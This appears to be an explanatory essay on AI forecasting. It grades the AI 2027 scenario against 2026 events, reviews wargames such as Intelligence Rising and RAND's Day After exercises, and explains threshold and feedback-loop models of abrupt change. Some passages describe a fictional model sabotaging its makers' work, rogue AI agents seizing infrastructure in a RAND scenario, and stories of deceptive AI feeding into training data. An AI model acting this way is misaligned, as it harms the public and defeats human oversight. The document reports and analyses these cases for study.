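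The story also says that training a model to write code would make it a good hacker. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, and attributed this ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) counts this as a close parallel. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which Astral Codex Ten posted in the month the story was published, had predicted that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did.

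Anthropic then gave Mythos to only about 40 organisations. In the story, OpenBrain also withholds a dangerous model, but mainly to use it for its own research, whereas Anthropic shared Mythos with companies that could fix the flaws.

The scenario's worst forecast about institutions concerns China. Its chapter "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, describes the Chinese leadership beginning to nationalise AI research and gather the best researchers and chips around one company. The August review found no sign of this. The scenario was much closer on the technical gap, putting Chinese models about six months behind the best American one when the review estimated about four, but knowing the size of that gap is not enough to predict how a government will respond.

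The authors also expected the public to care much more about AI. The share of Americans who name it as the country's main problem has barely moved in the survey they chose, and they call this their largest error. They now wonder whether they chose the wrong survey, since AI seems more prominent than it was a year ago. They may be right, but replacing a measure after a bad result can make almost any forecast look accurate.

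The race between American companies was also closer than AI 2027 predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, but in February the project estimated the real lead at no more than two months. Much of the plot depends on one company being far enough ahead that it could stop without being overtaken.

### The institutional breaks of 2026

Loose parallels are easy to find in a long story, so a prediction counts as a match here only if the same kind of actor does the same kind of thing, for a similar reason, within six months of the predicted date. Three events from 2026 can be checked against this standard.

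In February the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. A judge later blocked the designation. FutureSearch compares this with a scenario passage set in May 2027, in which new security rules lead OpenBrain to sideline or fire "AI safety sympathizers". In both, officials treat concern about safety as a sign of disloyalty. But the passage is set more than a year later and describes a company removing some of its own staff, not a government blacklisting a company.

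FutureSearch also notes that officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry. The Pentagon wanted to make Anthropic remove safeguards. In the story, the law is instead a possible way to take computers from weaker companies and give them to OpenBrain.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this and other interventions amount to a licensing system in practice. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting "something like the fight over Fable", presumably the dispute over Anthropic's models.

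The text doesn't support that claim if read strictly. In February 2027 the fictional president considers nationalising OpenBrain but "elects to hold off on major action for now". In July, rival companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but fail because "OpenBrain has enough buy-in from the President that they will not be slowed". The August export restrictions apply to chips and target China. The government never makes a leading American company withdraw a model from the market in these chapters. The real event went in the opposite direction from the July passage.

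The third event came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team asks for a halt in September 2027 after finding signs that a model is sabotaging its work. The argument against a halt is that "a unilateral pause in capabilities progress could hand the AI lead to China". A committee of company and government representatives then decides, and it chooses to slow development in only one of the two endings.

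Anthropic's delay resembles that ending in that a leading company put safety ahead of speed, but the reason, the decision-makers and the date all differ. The two endings also make a match easier to claim, because one or the other would fit whether or not the company slowed down.

None of the three events meets the standard. The closest match between the story and real government action is a less dramatic event. In the story, the Pentagon starts giving OpenBrain much more work in late 2026. The Pentagon actually signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, more than a year earlier than the story predicted.

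*AI 2027* contains institutional breaks, including a Chinese nationalisation and a joint committee running an American company, but the breaks that have occurred so far are different ones. For most of the story, the US government protects the leading company and buys its products. Until a crisis in October 2027, the scenario gives little space to the possibility that the government might slow the company down.

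These events were also much smaller breaks in capability than in policy. The withdrawn models were unavailable for less than three weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

### Slower forecasts and a fragile model

FutureSearch had expected slower progress from the start, citing research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* sets out its case and adds that engineers spend much of their effort choosing an approach, dividing the work and combining the results. An AI system could pass every programming test and still do these things badly. The paper also warns that using a model makes it hard to consider influences outside it.

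The June order supports FutureSearch's point about governments, though the interruption was short. In April 2026, before the order, one of FutureSearch's forecasters moved the expected date of superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. By then, Kokotajlo had moved his own forecast both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The two forecasts are still years apart, and neither date has arrived.

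Other critics examined the model behind the original dates. Its treatment of acceleration is especially fragile. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, and the whole infinite series adds up to

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On the accelerating path, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, however long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Raising that requirement from ten working years to a hundred delays the forecast by just over two months on this path, compared with 15 months if the doubling time is constant. The forecast therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve, and there were too few data in April 2025 to determine that shape.

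Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after receiving feedback, and the forecasts from its two versions moved from 2027 to 2029 and from 2028 to 2030. The authors later found a coding error that had made the forecast about nine months too early. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the earlier model, put full coding automation three to five years later. These corrections show that the story's date had much weaker support than the charts suggested, though they don't show that the story is impossible.

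The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether there will be a qualitative break at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They argue that better models can appear quickly while products, habits and institutions change slowly. Naam's finding that AI handles much shorter tasks inside companies than benchmarks suggest fits this view. Kokotajlo's account of chatbot use is some evidence against it, since he expected hundreds of millions of people to use chatbots in 2026 and now says that billions do. However, asking a chatbot questions is much easier than reorganising a company around it.

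Test scores from 2025 and 2026 cannot settle this dispute, because both accounts allow for steadily better models. METR's assessment of Anthropic is more relevant. If the company's progress doubled in speed and AI caused 80% of the gain, then AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. The story's multiplier for the end of 2026 is 1.9. The two figures measure slightly different things, and METR's estimate is imprecise. This is still the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has begun roughly on schedule, although it does not show that the loop will grow as strong as it does in the story.

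### When a forecast changes what it predicts

A forecast about people can change their behaviour, an effect called reflexivity. If American officials read that Chinese spies will steal a model in February 2027, they may improve security and prevent the theft. They may also conclude that a race is unavoidable and start one, which would help the forecast come true.

*AI 2027* attracted public attention. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, questioned Kokotajlo at length for the New York Times. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended the story, and the Centre for Future Generations informally consulted the AI Futures Project, which produced it, while building its own scenarios. When the project revised its dates, the press covered the change. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that articles by the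 Guardian and others contained substantial errors.

This is evidence of attention, but it falls well short of showing that any government or company made a different decision. Amodei's delay is the sort of action the authors wanted, but showing that they influenced it would require evidence from inside Anthropic. The influence on other forecasters is easier to see. The Centre for Future Generations used *AI 2027* as a source, so any agreement between the two is weaker support for either than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

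AI systems may also learn from stories about AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland remark that science fiction themes seem to appear in the behaviour of real models, which learn from internet text. A widely copied story about an AI system that deceives its makers could become part of that text. Nobody has shown that *AI 2027* has had this effect, but researchers could test the idea by training two small models on the same data and adding such stories for only one of them.

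Publishing a scenario can change what happens, which makes its grade harder to interpret. If a company reads a warning and avoids the predicted disaster, a grader will record the prediction as a miss. A fair grader would therefore separate predictions about what is technically possible from predictions about what people will decide, because readers can do little to change what is technically possible in the short term.

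### A recommendation in the form of a scenario

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which calls its Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". In Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country has to behave believably.

*Introducing Plan A* centres on an agreement that neither side can break unnoticed. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records and move them to data centres that each side may inspect. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would find 98.5% of chips, and calculates that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach a dangerous lead. The plan therefore has a deadline. In the mid-2030s the two countries stop at AI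 about as capable as the most gifted people, and use it to work on making more powerful systems safe.

Nobody can grade the plot as a prediction, because the authors will not have made a forecasting error if Washington never proposes the agreement. Readers can still question what the plot leaves out. One commenter on the announcement points out that in the plot the American government never simply takes over the AI companies, although it has legal means to try and many voters dislike them.

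Some of the scenario's underlying claims can be tested. Engineers will learn within a few years whether equipment for monitoring data centres can be ready in one to two years, as the authors believe, and auditors could check how many chips they can trace. The forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan can be tested only if the plan is not followed.

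## Exercises in which people play governments and AI companies

*AI 2027* drew on role-playing exercises, but its writers still decided what every government and company in the story would do. In a tabletop exercise, people play the decision-makers and respond to one another, so no one controls the whole story. For example, a team that steals a rival's research may provoke a blockade, which can take the story in a direction the designers hadn't planned.

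In an agent-based model, written rules take the place of the players, so a researcher can run it thousands of times and change one rule to see what difference it makes. Human players can think of moves that no rule covers, but each run takes hours, and no group plays the same way twice. (Some researchers now use language models as players, which makes repetition much cheaper.)

### One turn of Intelligence Rising

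Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) explains its rules and reports what happened in 43 games. Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years.

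In each turn, the teams negotiate and then choose their moves. Every team gets two policy actions, which it describes in its own words. For example, a government might offer more visas to AI researchers, and a company might poach a competitor's staff. A government that uses one action on winning the next election has only one left for everything else. Each team also divides its research effort among more powerful AI, new products and safety.

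Teams can keep policy actions or research plans secret, and every team commits before it knows what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out the combined results, using dice, personal judgement and each team's scores for money and for military, cyber and "soft" power. Suppose Microsoft signs a treaty to stop advancing AI until safety research catches up, but secretly carries on. In the same turn, China secretly hacks Microsoft. If the dice roll succeeds, China learns that Microsoft broke the treaty, but can't say so publicly without admitting the hack.

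New AI products also create problems, such as unemployment, that lower a global stability score unless somebody deals with them. The score starts at 7 out of 10 and can fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

A team that reaches the most advanced AI must decide whether to deploy it. If it does, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. If each system had, for illustration, an 80% chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe 64% of the time, and three would all be safe 51% of the time.

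### What happened in 43 games

Three facilitators ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which has a long-standing interest in AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38, including seven for think tanks or charities, seven for university courses and four for AI companies. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

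Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe most frequencies in words and give few counts.

| Event | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| Theft of AI models or research secrets | Among the most common events in all games |
| At least one team championing AI safety | Almost every game |
| Governments racing through companies they support | Most games |
| Governments racing directly, often after nationalising companies | A large minority |
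| China seizing Taiwan's chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
| The runner-up attacking the leader to stop it deploying advanced AI | Quite a few games |
| An agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly | A few games, usually with at least one team cheating |
| Use of nuclear weapons | A few games |
| A team delaying deployment of the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns | None |

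The last result is the most striking, because the facilitator offered the deploying team a delay in almost all games, and many players already knew the arguments for caution. Some teams agreed to pause earlier, and those games often ended better. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone a training run resembles these pauses more than a last-minute refusal to deploy.

In many of the games, a team did thorough safety work and the world still ended badly. A government that was behind expected to live permanently under its rival's values, so it attacked before the rival could deploy. The facilitators now believe that a good outcome depends on agreeing in advance that democratic and non-democratic governments will both keep their autonomy, but they admit they don't know how to stop the winner from breaking the agreement.

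### How the rules and the players shaped the results

The designers built some of these patterns into the game. Under the rules, companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually reacted late. The study also finds that nationalising a company is easier in China than in the United States, but the facilitators made American teams pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the 43 games don't add support for them.

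The speed of technical progress was also an assumption made by the designers, and the players had no part in it. In 2019 the designers made AI advance faster than they expected, so that players would take rapid change seriously. The faster pace turned out to be more accurate than their own estimates, but this was luck, because they had chosen it for teaching.

The study relies on the accounts of its three facilitators, who helped to design the game, judged the players' moves and then co-wrote the paper. They filled in documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied heavily on memory for the others. They also shared lessons with one another along the way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers would be. All three say they have become much more worried about a real war over AI, but they had watched dozens of fictional races, and imagining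 an event can make it seem more likely.

Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans. They generally portrayed China as careful about AI safety and at least as responsible as the United States. This shows how such people imagine the Chinese government, but Chinese officials playing themselves might behave very differently. The players also tended to portray a change from a Democratic to a Republican president as bad for international agreements, but the facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing one party's president to playing the other's.

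The choice of teams also matters. The game's companies are giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, although, according to the study, start-ups have led much of the real innovation. In the games, partnerships between the American government and AI companies very rarely involved the Defense Production Act. But in 2026 American officials threatened to use that law against Anthropic, a company with no equivalent among the four teams.

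### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND uses a shorter format for its "Day After AGI" exercises. In each, 10 to 16 people spend two hours advising the US president on an AI crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They usually act as members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The group recommends a response, hears how the crisis has developed and then recommends what to do next.

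In a Day After exercise, everyone is on the same side, and RAND writes the second stage in advance, so the group's decisions cannot change what happens next. The exercise is therefore closer to a written scenario than Intelligence Rising is. But senior officials can take part without preparation, and RAND can repeat it with many groups. Girven, a member of the RAND team, says it had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025, and describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

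*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of an exercise with 50 participants in all. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, and that they are spreading around the world and taking over factories. Seventeen of the participants were current or former government officials, including seven who had served at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official and 11 analysts.

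The participants' main difficulty was that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilise forces quickly to prevent a move against Taiwan. If AI agents were acting alone, the participants needed China's help to shut down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China in the first week could threaten the country whose help it would need in the second. Participants wanted a way to identify the source of an attack quickly and a private channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. They also listed measures that would be useful whoever was responsible, such as isolating infected data centres and protecting military communications.

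Participants disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, as in a civil defence campaign. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Neither of the two groups that discussed this reached a consensus.

In another scenario, participants disagreed about aims. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions that began with reports of a $200 billion Chinese programme to build AGI within a year. Participants then heard that an American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted government support. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding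 with Beijing. More intelligence about China's programme would not settle this dispute, because the two groups disagree about which danger is greater.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published set of these exercises, with ten sessions and 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, and it causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups try to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

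### European officials and a national champion

In 2026 RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila used the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had funded and publicly supported FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

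In the second stage, another developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but this had no effect on copies already on criminals' computers. Such a release is a break in what a government can do, even though AI capabilities have not advanced.

The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They wanted to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes an emergency. They also had no independent way to assess FlowGPT, so they had to rely on its developer's account. The American groups had similar trouble judging the company that thought it had built AGI. RAND helped design both exercises, so this similarity could partly reflect its choice of problems. But outsiders have had the same problem in real life, as METR did when Anthropic redacted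 much of the evidence about its own acceleration.

### Breaks that the designer chooses

RAND's exercises begin with a break that RAND has chosen. They can show how officials might respond to runaway AI agents, but they provide no evidence about whether such agents will appear. In Intelligence Rising, the designers fix the path of the technology, and the players decide whether to sign a treaty, nationalise a company or start a war. The game can therefore produce breaks in institutions that the designers didn't plan, but hardly any in technology.

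If designers keep choosing similar crises, officials will get good at handling those and stay unprepared for others. Both the European exercise and RAND's robot scenario begin with cyberattacks. AI companies seem to worry about cyberattacks too. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack.

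The companies have not published the design or results of these rehearsals. Governments are often just as secretive. In June 2024, more than 50 experts from governments and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, took part in a four-hour American exercise on an AI security incident. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) notes that the government kept the simulated incident secret, as is standard practice. The published record therefore omits many of the exercises in which company staff rehearse decisions they may actually face.

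### Why the frequencies don't carry over

An idea from an exercise can be useful even if it comes up only once. In RAND's robot scenario, all four groups wanted to coordinate with companies and foreign governments, but only one pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks needed to do it. The number of groups that noticed the problem doesn't measure how serious it is. Engineers can examine the networks and decide whether the government needs a separate system.

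Frequencies are much harder to use. Suppose the facilitators of Intelligence Rising offered a last-minute delay in 40 independent games and every team refused. If 7% of teams were willing to accept, the chance of 40 refusals in a row would be

(1 − 0.07)^40 ≈ 0.05

A statistician could then be fairly confident that fewer than 7% of similar teams would accept a delay. But this limit applies only to similar players under the same rules. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a team that waited might never get to deploy it. A real company would still exist the following month, and its directors could face lawsuits or prison if the system caused a disaster, so the chance that it would accept a delay could be far above 7%.

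Comparing two versions of a game would be more informative. A researcher could start every game with a treaty, give half the groups strict inspections and the other half weak ones, and count how often somebody cheats. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the number of games needed with each version would be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39

The experiment would need almost 80 games to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising took nearly four years to run 43. The experiment would be more practical in RAND's two-hour format, although RAND would have to add an opposing team. Smith and colleagues already suggest repeating the robot scenario with a new capability, such as rapid identification of the attacker, to see whether it helps participants respond.

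## How an agent-based model works and why its results can change abruptly

A computer could run all 80 games of the treaty experiment in seconds, but someone must first write down how every player decides.

### The parts of a model

The table lists what the modeller has to specify, with examples from the imaginary industry of ten AI companies that cut safety testing when they fall too far behind.

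| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The actors | Ten AI companies |
| States | What the program records about each actor | Months behind the leader; share of staff testing for safety |
| Decision rules | How an actor's situation leads to its next action | Halve safety testing when more than six months behind |
| Network | Whose actions each actor can see or affect | Everyone sees public releases; only partners see unreleased models |
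| Order of moves | Whether actors move together or in turn | All companies decide at the end of each quarter |
| Chance | What the program settles by a random draw | A research project has a 20% chance of success |

Every entry is an assumption, and published articles often leave some of them out. In 2006 the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues proposed ODD ("Overview, Design concepts, Details"), a standard format for describing these models. Modellers who follow it state the model's purpose, its actors and their states, the order of events, the use of chance, the starting values and the exact rules. With a complete description, another researcher can rebuild the model and check whether it behaves as reported.

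The modeller first runs the program many times with the same settings and different random draws. If testing collapses in 30 runs out of 100, the estimated frequency is 30%, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

With 10,000 runs, the error falls to about half a point. Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty from chance and cannot correct a wrong rule.

The modeller then changes a setting, such as the gap at which companies cut testing, and repeats the runs. Doing this for many combinations of two settings produces a map of outcomes. Over much of the map, a small change in a setting has little effect on the outcome. A tipping point is a value at which a small change has a large effect, and tipping points appear as sharp boundaries between regions of the map.

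### A hundred people in a square

The best-known example of such a boundary can be worked out by hand. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. People differ in what they would gain from a riot and how much an arrest would harm them, and the risk of arrest falls as more people riot.

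Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, with one person at each threshold. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

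The average threshold is 49.50 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. Forecasts based on the average could not distinguish the two crowds, and neither could most surveys. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

To calculate the outcome for any crowd, let r(t) be the share of people rioting at step t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or less. Then

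r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined.

The evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25 and varied its spread. As the standard deviation rises towards 12.2, the final number of rioters climbs slowly to about six. Just past 12.2 it jumps to nearly 100. A wider spread gives more people low thresholds, and at that point there are just enough of them for the riot to grow past the level where it used to stall.

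Chance differences in who turns up can have the same effect. Suppose 1% of a city's people have a threshold of 0%, 1% have a threshold of 1%, and so on, and crowds of 100 gather at random. The chance that a crowd contains nobody with a threshold of 0% is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that it contains exactly one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1% is about 14%. More than half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, while some others from the same city riot on a large scale.

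### The same model with firms and AI

The same model can describe 100 firms that are each deciding whether to let AI systems act without human approval, for example in placing orders or settling insurance claims. A firm may hold back because customers would blame it for being first if something went wrong, and may go ahead once so many rivals have done so that it would lose business by waiting. Its threshold is the number of other firms that must deploy before it does. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one firm at each, and every firm reconsiders once a month, one more firm deploys each month until all of them have.

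Suppose instead that no firm has a threshold of 50 and two have a threshold of 51. The number of deployments rises in a straight line for 50 months, and a forecaster would extend that line to 100. Deployment then stops at 50. No firm has changed its mind and no law has changed, so the first 50 months of data contain no warning. If one of the two firms later lowers its threshold to 50, deployment resumes and reaches 100.

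Firms also pay more attention to some companies than to others. Granovetter works through a case in which people give their friends' behaviour twice the weight of strangers' behaviour. Similarly, suppose an insurer will deploy once half the market has, and 48 of 100 firms have done so, including 15 of its 20 closest competitors. If the insurer counts those 20 competitors twice, it gets 63 deployments out of 120, or 52.5%, so it deploys.

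Granovetter and his co-workers could not find a general formula for such networks, so they simulated them. With most of the friendship patterns they tried, the crowd that had produced a riot of 100 most often produced a single rioter. The crowd that had produced one rioter was much more stable, and rarely reached more than five or ten rioters. Readers can repeat the exercise with Bravo's *Granovetter's threshold model of collective behaviour*, a version for the modelling program NetLogo with several network structures.

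### How much depends on rigid rules

Real managers don't have an exact number in mind. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the fixed threshold with a probability of acting:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold and L is the percentage of people already acting. With m = 0.2, someone whose threshold is 20 points above L has a 2% chance of acting. Someone whose threshold is one point above L has a 45% chance, so a single missing threshold hardly matters. People can also stop acting, which the original model did not allow.

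Macy and Evtushenko found that adding a little randomness to each person's behaviour made the crowd more predictable at Granovetter's tipping point, where the average threshold is 25 and the standard deviation is 12.2. With fixed thresholds, about a quarter of their random crowds reached almost full participation and the others failed. The average participation of 25% therefore described hardly any of the individual runs, which is why modellers need to look at the whole spread of results. With a little randomness, every crowd reached 100% within 25 steps, because sooner or later someone acted before their threshold was met and prompted others to join.

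The abrupt change remained, however. When Macy and Evtushenko mapped the outcomes for averages and standard deviations from 0 to 99, they found that the randomness had removed one unpredictable region and created another. Crowds in the new region have too few instigators to start under fixed thresholds, but an unplanned act occasionally sets them off. Even when a tipping point persists across changes to a model's rules, its exact position is therefore likely to depend on the details of those rules.

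Group size also affects how predictable the outcome is. In groups of 1,000, the random acts averaged out and everyone joined within ten steps, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable. Thousands of employers are adopting AI, so one eccentric firm will rarely decide the outcome. But only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so the temperament of one chief executive could decide the outcome among them.

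### Sorting and lock-in

Granovetter took the idea of thresholds from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose models of the early 1970s describe people who leave a neighbourhood when too few residents are of their own colour. As Macy and Evtushenko summarise it, people who would all tolerate a mixed area can still end up with little or no diversity. This happens because each family that moves makes both the area it leaves and the area it joins slightly less mixed, which may push another family past its limit.

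The same could happen among AI researchers. Suppose those who worry most about safety are content to be a minority at work but don't want to be almost alone. If a few leave one company for another, those who remain are closer to being almost alone, and more may follow. The industry could split into cautious and reckless companies even though nobody wanted this and average concern about safety across the industry stayed the same.

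The economist W. Brian Arthur described lock-in using a 1989 model of competing technologies. Customers arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose a customer's preference is worth 10 points and each existing user adds 2. Someone who prefers B will then choose A once A is six users ahead, because the extra users add 12 points, which outweighs the 10 for preferring B. From then on every customer chooses A, so its lead keeps growing.

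Until that moment the lead goes up or down by one with each customer, like repeated tosses of a coin. On average it takes 36 customers to reach a lead of six in either direction. The leader's share of new customers then jumps from about a half to all of them. The winner in Arthur's model depends only on who happened to arrive early, whereas in the firm example above, the order in which firms looked at one another made no difference to the final result. If early customers happen to choose AI agents that are easy to use and hard to supervise, better-supervised ones may fail to catch up later even if most people would have preferred them.

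### Breaks in the totals

Some of these abrupt changes can be modelled without simulating separate actors. Granovetter's formula r(t + 1) = F(r(t)) describes only the total, and it is correct when everyone sees everyone else and chance plays no part. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* recounts that Schelling also analysed such problems with one smooth curve for the whole population, and found that the same population could settle at several different levels.

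A feedback loop is an even simpler source of breaks. Suppose AI capability would double every 12 months with human researchers alone. AI initially adds 1% to the speed of research, and this contribution doubles each time capability doubles. For simplicity, the speed stays constant during each doubling.

| Doubling | Speed of research | Months it takes | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.01 | 11.9 | 12 |
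| 2nd | 1.02 | 11.8 | 24 |
| 4th | 1.08 | 11.1 | 46 |
| 6th | 1.32 | 9.1 | 66 |
| 8th | 2.28 | 5.3 | 78 |
| 10th | 6.12 | 2.0 | 84 |

For almost four years this looks like steady exponential growth. A forecaster who measured the first four doublings would find that they took 11.6 months on average and would expect the next six to take 69 months, but they take only 37. The rule is the same in every row, and the model contains no companies, governments or people.

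The example leaves out the fact that ideas tend to become harder to find. Suppose AI already does nearly all the research, so that research speed doubles with each doubling of capability, but each doubling also takes k times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the one before, so the tipping point is k = 2. If k is 1.8, the doublings get 10% shorter each time and the growth rate keeps rising. If k is 2.4, they get 20% longer each time and the growth rate keeps falling.

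### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has the same loop at its centre, but with many more parts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the model's forecast into stages. Until AI can do all of a company's coding, the model follows METR's time-horizon trend, adjusted for slower growth in computing and staff and for AI's help with research. It then tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, until AI matches the best human researcher. In the last stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The program runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, some based on data and the rest on intuition.

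Whether progress keeps accelerating depends largely on a version of k/2. If only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, but the doublings would get shorter in 38% of the simulations. Growth in computing also contributes to progress, so a fast take-off is possible even when better taste alone would not produce one.

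With so many parts, one doubtful assumption can move the result a long way. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. One of them, which governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could by itself move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and assumes that the tasks AI cannot do hold up everything else. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, researchers get through their work faster by a factor of

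1 / (1 − f)

The speedup is 2 when AI does half the tasks, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed, as does going from 0% to 50%. A steady rise in the share of automated tasks can therefore have little effect for years and then a very large one as the share nears 100%.

METR explains that testing the simpler model on data from before 2026 is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. A feedback loop that is still weak has almost no visible effect on the data, so forecasters can't use past data to estimate how strong it will become.

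The AI Futures Model did badly in its first serious check, in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The model included the right kind of break but badly underestimated how soon it would become large. They now expect AI to match the best human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

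Lorica notes, however, that METR's estimate of the total acceleration falls from about 2 to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' AI models. With the lower figure, the model would look much less wrong.

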